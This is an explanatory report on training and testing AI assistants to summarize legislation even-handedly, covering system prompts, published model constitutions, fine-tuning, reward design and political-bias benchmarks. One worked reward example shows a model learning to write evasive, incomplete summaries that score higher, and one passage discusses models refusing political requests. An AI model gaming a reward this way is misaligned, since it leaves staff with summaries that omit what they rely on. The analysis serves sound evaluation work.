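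*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the official rationale for each. A grader model scored how close the results were to the real documents, and the best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. All six did well on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but gave plausible but unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones.

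Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of the context is a greater risk for legislators than a stable political bias. Their data cannot rule out such a bias, because they studied only 15 proposals and did not compare sponsors from different parties. Invented reasons can also favour a side. If a model made up a weak argument for the voter identification bill and attributed it to the sponsor, opponents could easily refute it.

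Models also differ in how many goals they identify in a bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, xAI's Grok put more than 70% of its analytical weight on a single policy dimension per bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals. A model that treated the voter identification bill only as an anti-fraud measure might leave out the free card and the $30 million, whichever party had sponsored it.

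## Training a model to follow an institution's standard

An institution that finds its assistant's summaries one-sided can try to correct them in four ways. It can write its rules into the system prompt, or choose a model that the developer has trained on suitable written principles. If it can train a model itself, it can fine-tune one on its experts' summaries, or use reinforcement learning to reward summaries that score well against a rubric. Most legislatures buy finished products, so the system prompt is often the only thing they can change.

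### House rules in a system prompt

Staff first have to turn each house rule into an instruction that a model can act on. "Use careful language" leaves too much to guesswork, while "do not use words such as 'rampant' outside quotations" is clear. Staff then run the assistant on bills that their own analysts have already summarized, note which rules it breaks, rewrite those instructions and try again. A prompt for a research service's public briefings might read:

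> You are drafting for researchers who serve members of every party. Describe all the main provisions of the bill before any argument about it. Attribute each claim about the bill's effects to the person or group that made it, and note whether they gave evidence. Mark any conclusion of your own so that an analyst can accept or remove it. Do not recommend a vote. If you do not have the text of the law that the bill amends, say so.

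Anthropic uses the same method for Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The system prompt includes instructions to give balanced information on political questions and to use neutral terminology, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company found that the prompt can substantially change the answers, but warned that this is "not a foolproof method".

Instructions probably work best for things the model can already do, such as avoiding a word. They work less well at correcting a weakness in how it handles long texts. Cunningham and colleagues told models to give every speaker in a debate equal attention, but the instruction had no significant effect, and reducing the imbalance required a change of procedure. Instructions also cannot supply missing information, so the sample prompt ends by asking the model to say when it lacks the existing law.

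The main advantage of a prompt is that it takes little work to write and can be reused with another model. If a supplier withdraws a model at short notice, staff can give the prompt to the replacement the same day, though they still have to test the result.

### Written principles used in training

No prompt covers every case, and when the prompt gives no instruction, the model relies on its training. Some developers now use a long public document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, to help set the model's default behavior.

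Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Typically, a model with access to such a document writes example answers that follow it, and the developer fine-tunes the next model on them. A model also ranks several answers to the same request by how well they follow the document, and reinforcement learning then makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. For example, under a principle favouring neutral terms, a summary that describes what the voter identification bill "would require" should rank above one that calls the bill "common-sense".

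*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that the model should, by default, be seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum. The model should give balanced information, use neutral terms where possible, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also avoid volunteering political opinions, as "most professionals interacting with the public" do.

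That comparison is broader than one with civil servants would be. It covers a pharmacist who keeps quiet about politics at the counter and a researcher writing a public briefing. A civil servant also keeps quiet about personal opinions, but must write the minister's speech in favour of the bill. Anthropic's defaults were not designed mainly for civil servants. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. These include conversations with people who are following the news, trying to use government services or researching policy for work.

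The constitution does allow the model to write the minister's speech. Organizations that build products on the model, which Anthropic calls operators, may turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. A persuasive essay written on request does not count as a lie, because the model and the person asking both know that it does not express the model's own view. The constitution adds that operators' instructions do not change the norms for judging an answer, but do change which answer is best. This is close to how the House of Commons Library treats a member who asks only for the arguments in favour of a bill.

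Anthropic's constitution treats deliberately noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty and calls them "epistemic cowardice". A model that followed this standard would not write "views differ" about the unsourced claim of thousands of fraudulent votes. On this point the constitution is closer to Fisher's position than to Mulhollan's.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer to develop a model's judgement rather than give it strict rules, partly because training on a narrow behaviour can have wide effects. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the user. If they are right, a research service should be careful about training a model to give both sides every time, because the habit could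 spread to questions that have a clear answer.

However, the same paper lists the advantages of rules. Rules are predictable, make it easier to see when a model breaks them, and make manipulation harder. A research service needs these advantages because it has to convince members who already suspect it of favouring the other party. If a member complains, the service can point to the rule on attribution and the sentence that complies with it, whereas showing that a model has good judgement would be much harder.

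In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several bear on contested subjects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency includes helping people to understand and choose for themselves. Care includes following the relevant professional norms. A model that followed those norms well would write differently for a CRS analyst than for a minister's press office, but it would first have to work out whose norms applied.

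Earlier editions of the Model Spec dealt with contested subjects more directly. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that the document explicitly embraced intellectual freedom. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes its principle that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". In that edition, OpenAI also told models to take an objective point of view by default and to give positions attention in proportion to their factual support. The proportionality rule is a sensible guard against false balance, but it offers little help with disputes about values.

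Much of this approach has probably survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October edition with the previous one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Impartial summaries involve many difficult cases. For example, people disagree about whether a summary may call the evidence for a bill weak, even if they agree that it should not call the bill wicked.

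The October edition also drops most of OpenAI's rules on style, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, which leaves more for the institution to specify. The institution has the authority to do so because the Spec allows whoever builds an application to direct the model within OpenAI's limits. Users can then direct it within the limits set by both OpenAI and the builder.

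The main weakness of this route is that the institution does not control it. Anthropic lets anyone copy and adapt its constitution without permission, but a parliament that rewrote the passage on politics would not change any model's behaviour until somebody trained a model on the new text. The documents also describe aims that the models may not meet. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this about Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

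The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argued in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's constitution barely addresses how anyone could hold the company to it. A member who thinks a briefing is unfair can complain to the research service's director. But it is not obvious whom she could complain to about a model's default behavior, which the director could not change.

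### Fine-tuning on experts' summaries

Research services have decades of good examples, so imitation seems like the natural way to teach a model their house standard. The best-known dataset for bills is BillSum, which Anastassia Kornilova and Vlad Eidelman published in 2019. It pairs about 22,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1993 and 2018 with summaries by CRS analysts. Of these, 18,949 are for training and 3,269 for testing. Another 1,237 bills from California, with the state's own summaries, are for testing whether a model trained on federal bills can summarize another legislature's. BillSum includes only medium-length bills, from 5,000 to 20,000 characters, so a model trained on it gets no practice in summarizing a 900-page bill in one page.

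To fine-tune a model on such pairs, a developer gives it a bill and checks what probability it assigns to each successive token of the analyst's summary. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is

loss = −[ln P(t₁ | x) + ln P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)].

Here x is the bill and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the analyst's summary. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, whether it is the "three" in "within three days" or an "also" that the analyst could have left out. The model can therefore lower its loss mostly by matching ordinary phrasing, and very little by getting right the few words that decide what the law would be.

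The usual way to score the results has the same weakness. Kornilova and Eidelman used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with an expert's. Suppose the expert wrote "Requires a voter to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person." A summary that replaced "Requires" with "Allows" would match 13 of the 14 words but misstate the law. The summary "People without photo identification could not cast an ordinary ballot at a polling station" would be right but match only seven.

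A later public dataset pairs the CRS's summaries of bills from the 2021–2022 Congress with a model's summaries from before and after training. Before training, the model mostly copied the opening of the bill. Afterwards it wrote sentences that could pass for the CRS's own, nearly all of them beginning "This bill". One bill would repeal part of a 1996 welfare law. The CRS explained that this part imposes a lifetime ban on people convicted of certain offences. Eight versions of the trained model summarized the same bill. All correctly began by saying that it repeals something, but two wrote that the ban applies to people in prison, and two others mentioned Social Security.

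These models are small and old by current standards, and a leading model of late 2026 would make fewer such mistakes. But the training data is also a cause. The bill names the 1996 law and the part to be repealed, and an analyst looks it up. The training pair contains the bill and the finished summary, but not the statute she read, the conversation she had with a colleague or the draft she discarded. The summaries therefore state facts about current law that are not in the bills, and a model trained on thousands of these pairs can learn to write such statements without having the facts. For the voter identification bill, it might begin a sentence with "Current law requires" and invent the rest.

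One remedy is to include the existing law in each training example, along with notes on why the analyst treated some provisions as significant. The model could then learn from something closer to the analyst's reasoning, but writing the notes would be expensive.

An institution's writing style changes over time. CRS summaries from 2013 and 2014 start with verbs such as "Requires", while those from 2021 and 2022 start with "This bill requires". A model trained on all of BillSum would learn much of the older style. More seriously, CRS bill summaries contain no arguments for or against a bill, so a model cannot learn from them how to give competing views reasonable weight. A research service would need to train the model on its briefings for that, and the model would also pick up any habits of the staff who wrote them, including a reluctance to reach conclusions.

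The House of Commons Library's confidential answers to members are the largest store of examples, but also the hardest to use. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so an assistant fine-tuned on these answers might show one member what another had asked. Many of the answers are also deliberately one-sided. Unless each example includes the original question and the kind of reader it was for, the model would learn that the Library sometimes argues for one party and sometimes for the other, apparently at random.

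Fine-tuning suits format, vocabulary and the order of material in a summary. The institution needs a model it can train, which rules out most finished products. The European Parliament may have this option, because its planned Hub includes models from Meta and Mistral, and both companies have released models that others can train.

### Rewarding summaries that meet a rubric

Reinforcement learning needs scores instead of expert examples, and Anthropic has used it to train models for political fairness. In November 2025 the company published seven examples of the "character traits" on which it had trained models since early 2024. The training rewarded answers that came closer to these traits.

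The traits are written in the first person. In one, the model tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". According to the others, it should explain different perspectives instead of defending only liberal or only conservative ones, avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues, and keep personal opinions out of its answers on subjects such as abortion and gun control. It should also respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. It should present data without suggesting that people need to change their minds, and avoid propaganda or rhetoric that could unduly alter their political views.

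Most of these traits are good targets for a public briefing, but some could cause trouble in other work. An official who tells a minister that the police recorded only seven cases may well be trying to change the minister's mind, and frank advice sometimes requires that. The trait about seeming neither conservative nor liberal could conflict with objectivity because it depends on how an answer comes across. When the evidence favours one party, the clearest sentence about it may sound partisan, and a vaguer one would then fit the trait better. Anthropic describes the process as experimental and revises the traits regularly. Customers who build tools on its models may also configure them differently, within its usage policy.

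An institution with a model of its own could replace these traits with a rubric drawn from its house rules. Training would then raise the probability of summaries that score above the average for the same bill. The aim is to maximize

average reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving them. The hard part is the reward.

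Suppose a research service scores each summary from 0 to 1 on coverage, wording, balance and the absence of a recommendation, and takes the average. The model writes this about the voter identification bill:

> The bill would require voters to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person. It provides $30 million. Supporters and opponents disagree about its effects.

The summary includes two of the four provisions, so it gets 0.5 for coverage. It has no loaded words, favours nobody and recommends nothing, so it gets 1 for everything else. The model also writes this:

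> The bill would crack down on impersonation by requiring voters to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person. Voters could get a free identity card. Those without identification could cast a provisional ballot, which would count if they showed identification within three days. The bill provides $30 million. Its sponsor says it would deter people from voting under another person's name. Opponents say it would be inconvenient for some.

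This one has all four provisions and gets 1 for coverage. The grader gives it 0.5 for wording because of "crack down on", 0.8 for balance because it understates the opponents' case, and 1 for making no recommendation. The averages are

evasive summary: (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.875

complete summary: (1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.825.

Training would therefore make summaries like the evasive one more probable. The gap is only 0.05, but some common methods rescale the scores for each bill, which can make a small gap affect training as much as a large one. Over thousands of bills, the model would learn to leave out whatever is difficult to phrase safely.

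Three of the four criteria reward the absence of a fault, and the easiest way to avoid faults is to write less. Even a blank page would score 0.75. The service can correct this by multiplying the coverage score by the average of the other three. The evasive summary then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, and the complete one scores 1 × 0.77 = 0.77.

Other formulas produce different rankings. The table adds the blank page, with scores of 1 and 0, and a summary, with scores of 0.8 and 1, that has all four provisions but is full of loaded words.

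| Reward | Evasive | Complete, one loaded phrase | Complete, loaded throughout | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Coverage × average of the other three | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest of the four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying all the scores together again ranks the evasive summary first. Multiplying only by coverage ranks it last of the three real summaries, below one that no research service would publish. The choice depends on whether someone will edit the draft. An analyst who edits every draft can quickly delete "crack down on", but will notice a missing provision only if she has read the bill, so coverage should come first. If nobody will edit the text, the service could also set the reward to zero whenever the wording score falls below some minimum.

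A model can raise its coverage score by listing every clause, so summaries need a word limit. It can also raise the score by including more of one side's material, so the service should score each side separately and use the lower figure. A debate summary with all five of the supporters' arguments but only one of the opponents' five would then get 0.2 instead of 0.6.

The grader is a further source of error, and its errors do more harm in training than in testing. If a grader model wrongly treats "disenfranchise" as loaded in every context, a test score is slightly off, but a model trained with that grader stops using the word even where it is accurate. The model may also learn patterns that score well without helping the reader, such as ending every summary with a sentence for each side. The service should therefore test the finished model using human reviewers and a different grader from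 the one used in training. The service also needs staff who can run this kind of training, which few legislatures have.

### Which rules to train and which to leave as instructions

Training suits rules that hold in every institution. A rule that depends on whom the adviser serves belongs in the instructions, because training it into a model that everyone uses would make the model worse for some users. The table groups the main rules this way.

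| Rule | Where it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not invent facts, sources or quotations | Training | No institution wants an exception |
| Keep track of who made each claim | Training | Every adviser needs to know this, even when a ministry then speaks in its own voice |
| Ask both parties for the same strength of evidence | Training | Auditors and officials need this as much as researchers do |
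| Include the provisions that each side relies on | Training | A minister needs to know the bill's weak points as well |
| Avoid loaded words | Training, with a local list in the instructions | Slogans differ between countries and change quickly |
| Follow the house format | Instructions, or fine-tuning if they fail | Mistakes are easy to see and do little harm |
| Present the other side's arguments | Instructions | A public briefing needs them, but a minister's speech may not |
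| Make recommendations | Instructions | Officials should, the CRS may not, and auditors may only within limits |
| Stop writing new arguments for ministers before an election | Instructions, with the date | The rule applies for a few weeks at a time |

The fourth criterion in the reward example, that the response makes no recommendation, is a poor one for a model that several kinds of institution will use. A ministry's assistant trained on it would learn to withhold the advice that officials are expected to give.

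A developer can train the model to follow whichever standard its instructions contain. It would give the model the same voter identification bill under system prompts from a research service, a ministry and an audit office, and have the grader score each response against that institution's rubric. A response that made a recommendation would lose marks under the research service's rubric and gain them under the ministry's. Under the audit office's rubric, a response would lose marks for discussing whether voters should have to show identification at all. The developer would need three rubrics instead of one, and people from each institution to write them.

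Because so much is left to instructions, a party that controlled the chamber's administration could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to emphasize that party's arguments slightly more, and most users would never see it. Rules a developer has trained into the model are harder to remove, which is the best argument for training in more of them. But members would then depend on a company's idea of fairness, and would have even less chance of changing it.

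A legislature can reduce the risk by publishing its system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude.ai, and by requiring members from more than one party to approve any change. A ministry could also publish the permanent part of its prompt, except for instructions that reveal advice to ministers. Neither step helps much if the vendor adds instructions that the institution cannot read, so a buyer should ask to see them before signing a contract.

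## Automated tests of even-handedness

A vendor's instructions show how an assistant is supposed to behave, but someone has to send it requests and score the answers to find out how it actually behaves. A proper test produces thousands of answers, too many for staff to read, so developers use a grader model to score them. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. A research service could borrow their methods, but neither company designed its test for bill summaries.

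### Anthropic's paired prompts

A paired-prompts test sends a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the two answers. One pair might be "Argue that voters should have to show photo identification" and "Argue that voters should not have to show photo identification". The test that Anthropic published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The pairs cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about which research supports a position.

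A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, meaning both answers are helpful and have similar depth, effort and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. The second measure is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example with a sentence beginning "However". The third is whether the model refuses the request.

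For each pair, the grader gives a probability that the answers are even-handed. Anthropic uses 0.5 as the cutoff for passing and reports the percentage of pairs that pass. A pair with a probability of 0.51 therefore counts as much as one with 0.99, and a score of 95% does not mean that the typical answer was 95% balanced.

The table gives the results for six models. "Reasoning" is working that a model writes out before it answers.

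| Model | Reasoning | System prompt | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lowest setting | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | On | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Off | Claude.ai's | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | Claude.ai's | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Low | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not stated | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic's own models were tested with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 was tested without one. But Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest, so the prompts do not explain every difference. Anthropic regards the top four models as about equal. A parliament that uses one of these models through another company's product will have a different system prompt, so the model's results could be better or worse than any in the table.

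Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5% and Sonnet 4.5 at 3%, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

Whether a high figure is good depends on whom the assistant serves. A member may ask in confidence for the arguments in favour of a bill and not the opposing ones. An auditor's assistant should decline to argue that voters ought to show identification, but the third measure would count this correct answer as a refusal.

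The main measure has a more serious problem when the evidence favours one side. Consider the pair "Argue that voter impersonation is common" and "Argue that voter impersonation is rare". In the invented example, police counts support the second claim, while only an unsourced estimate supports the first. An honest model would write a stronger answer to the second request, and a grader that looked for equally strong evidence would mark the pair down. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies that similarly found that models which focus on accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side. A research service that borrows the method should tell its grader to compare the effort and care in the two answers rather than how convincing they are.

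### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which appeared a month before Anthropic's test, scores answers one at a time. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. For the voter identification bill, the neutral question might be "What would this bill change?", the charged liberal one "Why are they trying to stop poor people from voting?" and the charged conservative one "Why do they want to let cheats vote?"

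GPT-5 in its reasoning mode graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults, and the table shows what each would look like in a summary of the bill.

| Fault | What the grader looks for | Example in a bill summary |
|---|---|---|
| Personal political expression | The model presents a political opinion as its own | "The bill is a sensible safeguard." |
| Asymmetric coverage | The answer stresses one legitimate view or omits others, although the user did not ask for one side | It gives the sponsor's argument but not the opponents' |
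| User escalation | The answer repeats and amplifies the slant of the question | A user asks about "strict" rules and the summary calls them "draconian" |
| User invalidation | The answer dismisses the user's political view, beyond disagreeing on facts | It puts the user's word "fraud" in scare quotes |
| Political refusal | The model declines without a valid reason | It will not summarize the bill because elections are a sensitive subject |

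The exception for users who want one side is sensible and matches the House of Commons Library's rule for confidential answers. The first category is harder to apply because a grader could mistake a conclusion about evidence, such as "No available evidence shows that impersonation is common", for the model's own political opinion. A service that lets its assistant assess evidence would have to add examples of permitted conclusions to the grader's instructions.

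Two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate good practice also scored above zero, so a small positive score does not prove bias. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

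The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. Asymmetric coverage should worry a research service most, because a summary can have it without using any loaded words.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 5% of answers were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 0.2% of political answers showed signs of bias. A far larger share of a legislature's work is political, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often staff would encounter a biased answer.

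The two companies' tests can give different results for the same answers. If a model wrote an equally one-sided answer to each side's question, the pair could pass Anthropic's main measure, while both answers could lose marks on OpenAI's. Two fair answers of very different depth could fail Anthropic's measure but lose no marks on OpenAI's. OpenAI compared only its own models, so its finding that GPT-5 was the least biased of them is compatible with GPT-5's fifth place in Anthropic's table. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, so its test would not show whether a research assistant that looks up its own sources favours a side by choosing them badly.

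### Scores in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date because developers have since released several generations of models. Anthropic has kept using its test. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

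In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's pre-release tests, gave it a score of 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

A score of 98.3% means about 23 failures among 1,350 pairs, compared with about 69 at 94.9%. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Research staff seldom need either, so the higher score gives little reason to expect better bill summaries.

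Small differences between models' scores can also come from the test itself. In June, Anthropic changed how its software handles answers in unusual formats, and older models' scores shifted slightly. The prompt pairs have been public since November 2025, so a developer could train a model on them, even by accident. A good score on new pairs would be better evidence of even-handedness.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small test of even-handedness. The site noted that Anthropic had reported a 99% score for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October. It then ran 36 prompt pairs of its own through Sonnet, Haiku and two models from other companies, using a judge that Anthropic had not made. The judge rated the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. In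 repeat runs, the site found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

There are too few pairs to confirm or contradict the 99% figure. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a rate of about 90%. In April, Anthropic was working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations.

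### How far to trust a grader model

Claude models still grade Claude in Anthropic's test, and OpenAI used one of the models it was testing as the grader. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. The Claude grader showed no gross favouritism in the 2025 results, since it placed Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of both Claude models.

Anthropic also had other models grade 250 of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of verdicts about even-handedness and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar test agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

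Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass and two graders will often agree by luck. The six models' average score was 89.5%. Suppose two graders each passed 89.5% of pairs at random, without reading them. Both would pass 0.895², or 80.1%, and both would fail 0.105², or 1.1%, so they would agree on about 81%. A common correction for luck, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.812) ÷ (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.57.

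A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.57 suggests moderate agreement, but it is a rough estimate because it assumes that GPT-5 passed pairs as often as Claude did.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, for example when an answer gives a side's weakest argument and neither notices. The lower agreement rate among people shows that they were less consistent, but it does not show that they were worse judges. Some may have disagreed because fairness is disputed, and a grader model that always returns the same verdict hides such disputes.

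The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed these cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or in which one answer was clearly better argued than the other. Claude failed both kinds, so Llama 4's 66% partly reflects Claude's strictness. Strict grading is better for a research service, because a lenient grader would accept a full answer to the bill's sponsor and "people have different perspectives on this" to its leading opponent.

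Both graders had the same written criterion but applied it differently. An earlier paper, *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024), examined more directly whether a model can apply a written neutrality rule. Wikipedia's volunteer editors enforce its "neutral point of view" policy by rewriting biased passages, and the paper used those edits to test whether language models could detect and correct breaches of the policy.

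The models were poor at detecting bias, correctly classifying only 64% of edits in a set split equally between biased and neutral, where guessing would give 50%. Some flagged too many edits as biased and others too few. A grader this inaccurate would be almost useless where bias is uncommon. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 summaries are biased and the grader classifies 64% of each kind correctly. It would flag 64 biased summaries and 324 fair ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false.

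The models did better at correction. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that neutrality did not require, such as grammar edits. Such changes are risky in a bill summary, where changing "may" to "will" would misstate the bill. Paid online raters nevertheless judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' in 70% of cases. A service that judged its assistant by public reaction could therefore approve rewrites that its own experts would reject.

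Those models are more than two years old, and current ones probably detect bias better. But the 2025 disagreement over Llama 4 suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how the rule is worded. A grader has much less to decide when asked "Does the summary mention that voters without identification have three days to show it?" than when asked "Is this summary neutral?", which requires deciding what neutral means.

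A service can also test its grader before relying on it. Staff take 200 summaries they consider fair and make a copy of each with one deliberate fault. They might delete the provisional ballot, insert "rampant", or attribute the three-day deadline to opponents as if it were only a complaint. For each type of fault, the grader's hit rate is the share of faulty copies it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of originals it flags. The grader will probably catch nearly every "rampant" but miss more of the false attributions. If so, people should keep checking attribution.

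### Essays and opinions are not bill summaries

Even with a perfect grader, the companies' scores would not measure how fairly a model summarizes a bill. Most of the prompts call for arguments, essays, stories or opinions and include no document. Without a source document, nobody can calculate how much of it the answer covers or check whether the answer leaves out a provision such as a free identity card.

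The prompts also differ from what most people ask. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people who used Claude for the election wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. In an earlier sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. Neither analysis covers legislative staff in particular, but the findings cast doubt on whether a model's skill at writing matched persuasive essays is a good guide to its even-handedness in everyday use.

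Paired prompts suit some of the work of impartial staff, such as a research service's confidential answers to members who want opposite arguments. A ministry could also use the method by asking for one speech introducing photo identification and another, for a later government, abolishing it, then having a grader compare their quality. The method does not suit a public briefing, because one text serves everyone and there is no second answer to compare it with.

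Testing a briefing directly for neutrality would require agreement on what a neutral version looks like. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that true political neutrality in AI is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. A label-swap test, which changes only the sponsor's party, avoids part of this problem because people who disagree about the ideal summary can still agree that the sponsor's party should not decide whether it includes the main objection.

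### A label-swap test on the voter identification bill

The tester first assembles a source containing the bill, the current law, and statements by the sponsor and an opponent. The opponent makes the main objection to the bill, that some eligible voters would fail to get a card or to return within three days. The tester prepares two versions of the source, identical except that the sponsor is "Representative Lee (Democrat)" in one and "Representative Lee (Republican)" in the other. The opponent has no party label in either version.

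The model then summarizes each version 200 times with the same instructions, because a single pair of summaries could differ by chance. Before scoring, a program removes the sponsor's party from the summaries and shuffles them. A person or grader model records whether each one includes the main objection.

Suppose the objection appears in 124 of the 200 summaries with a Democratic sponsor (62%) and in 96 of the 200 with a Republican one (48%). These numbers are invented. The difference is

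0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise. For two separate groups of summaries it is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200) = √(0.001178 + 0.001248) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference:

14 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or roughly 4 to 24 points.

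The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model probably does omit the main objection more often when the sponsor is labeled a Republican. The size of the effect is much less certain. A gap of 4 points would be hard to notice in daily work, while a gap of 24 points would mean that the party label determined whether about a quarter of summaries included the objection. With 800 summaries under each label and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 19 points.

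Mistakes in scoring also affect the gap. Suppose the grader recognizes the objection in 90% of the summaries that include it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that do not. If the true share is p, the recorded share is

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p.

Grading mistakes that are equally common under both party labels make a model look fairer than it is. If the recorded gap is only 85% of the true one, 14 recorded points would mean a true gap of about 16.5. If the grader could see the party, its mistakes might differ between the labels and create a gap where none existed, so the party is removed before grading.

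The interval also covers only one bill, and the model may treat the parties differently on elections but identically on farm subsidies. To learn about bills in general, the tester needs many bills, because more summaries of the same few would not show how the model treats others. The tester could, for example, take 40 bills, produce ten summaries of each under each label, and average the 40 gaps. If those gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average would be 25 ÷ √40, or about 4 points.

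The choice of bills matters because some pairings of party and bill are surprising. In the United States, Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to propose photo identification for voters, so a human researcher might reasonably mention that such a bill had a Democratic sponsor. The unexpected sponsor doesn't justify adding or dropping an objection, but it could make a model behave unusually. A fair selection would include bills typical of each party and some that either might sponsor, such as one to repair a bridge.

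The tester should decide in advance which result counts most, because someone who compares 20 features of the summaries, such as the length of the sponsor's argument, can expect about one to show a statistically significant gap by chance alone.

### Faults that a label swap misses

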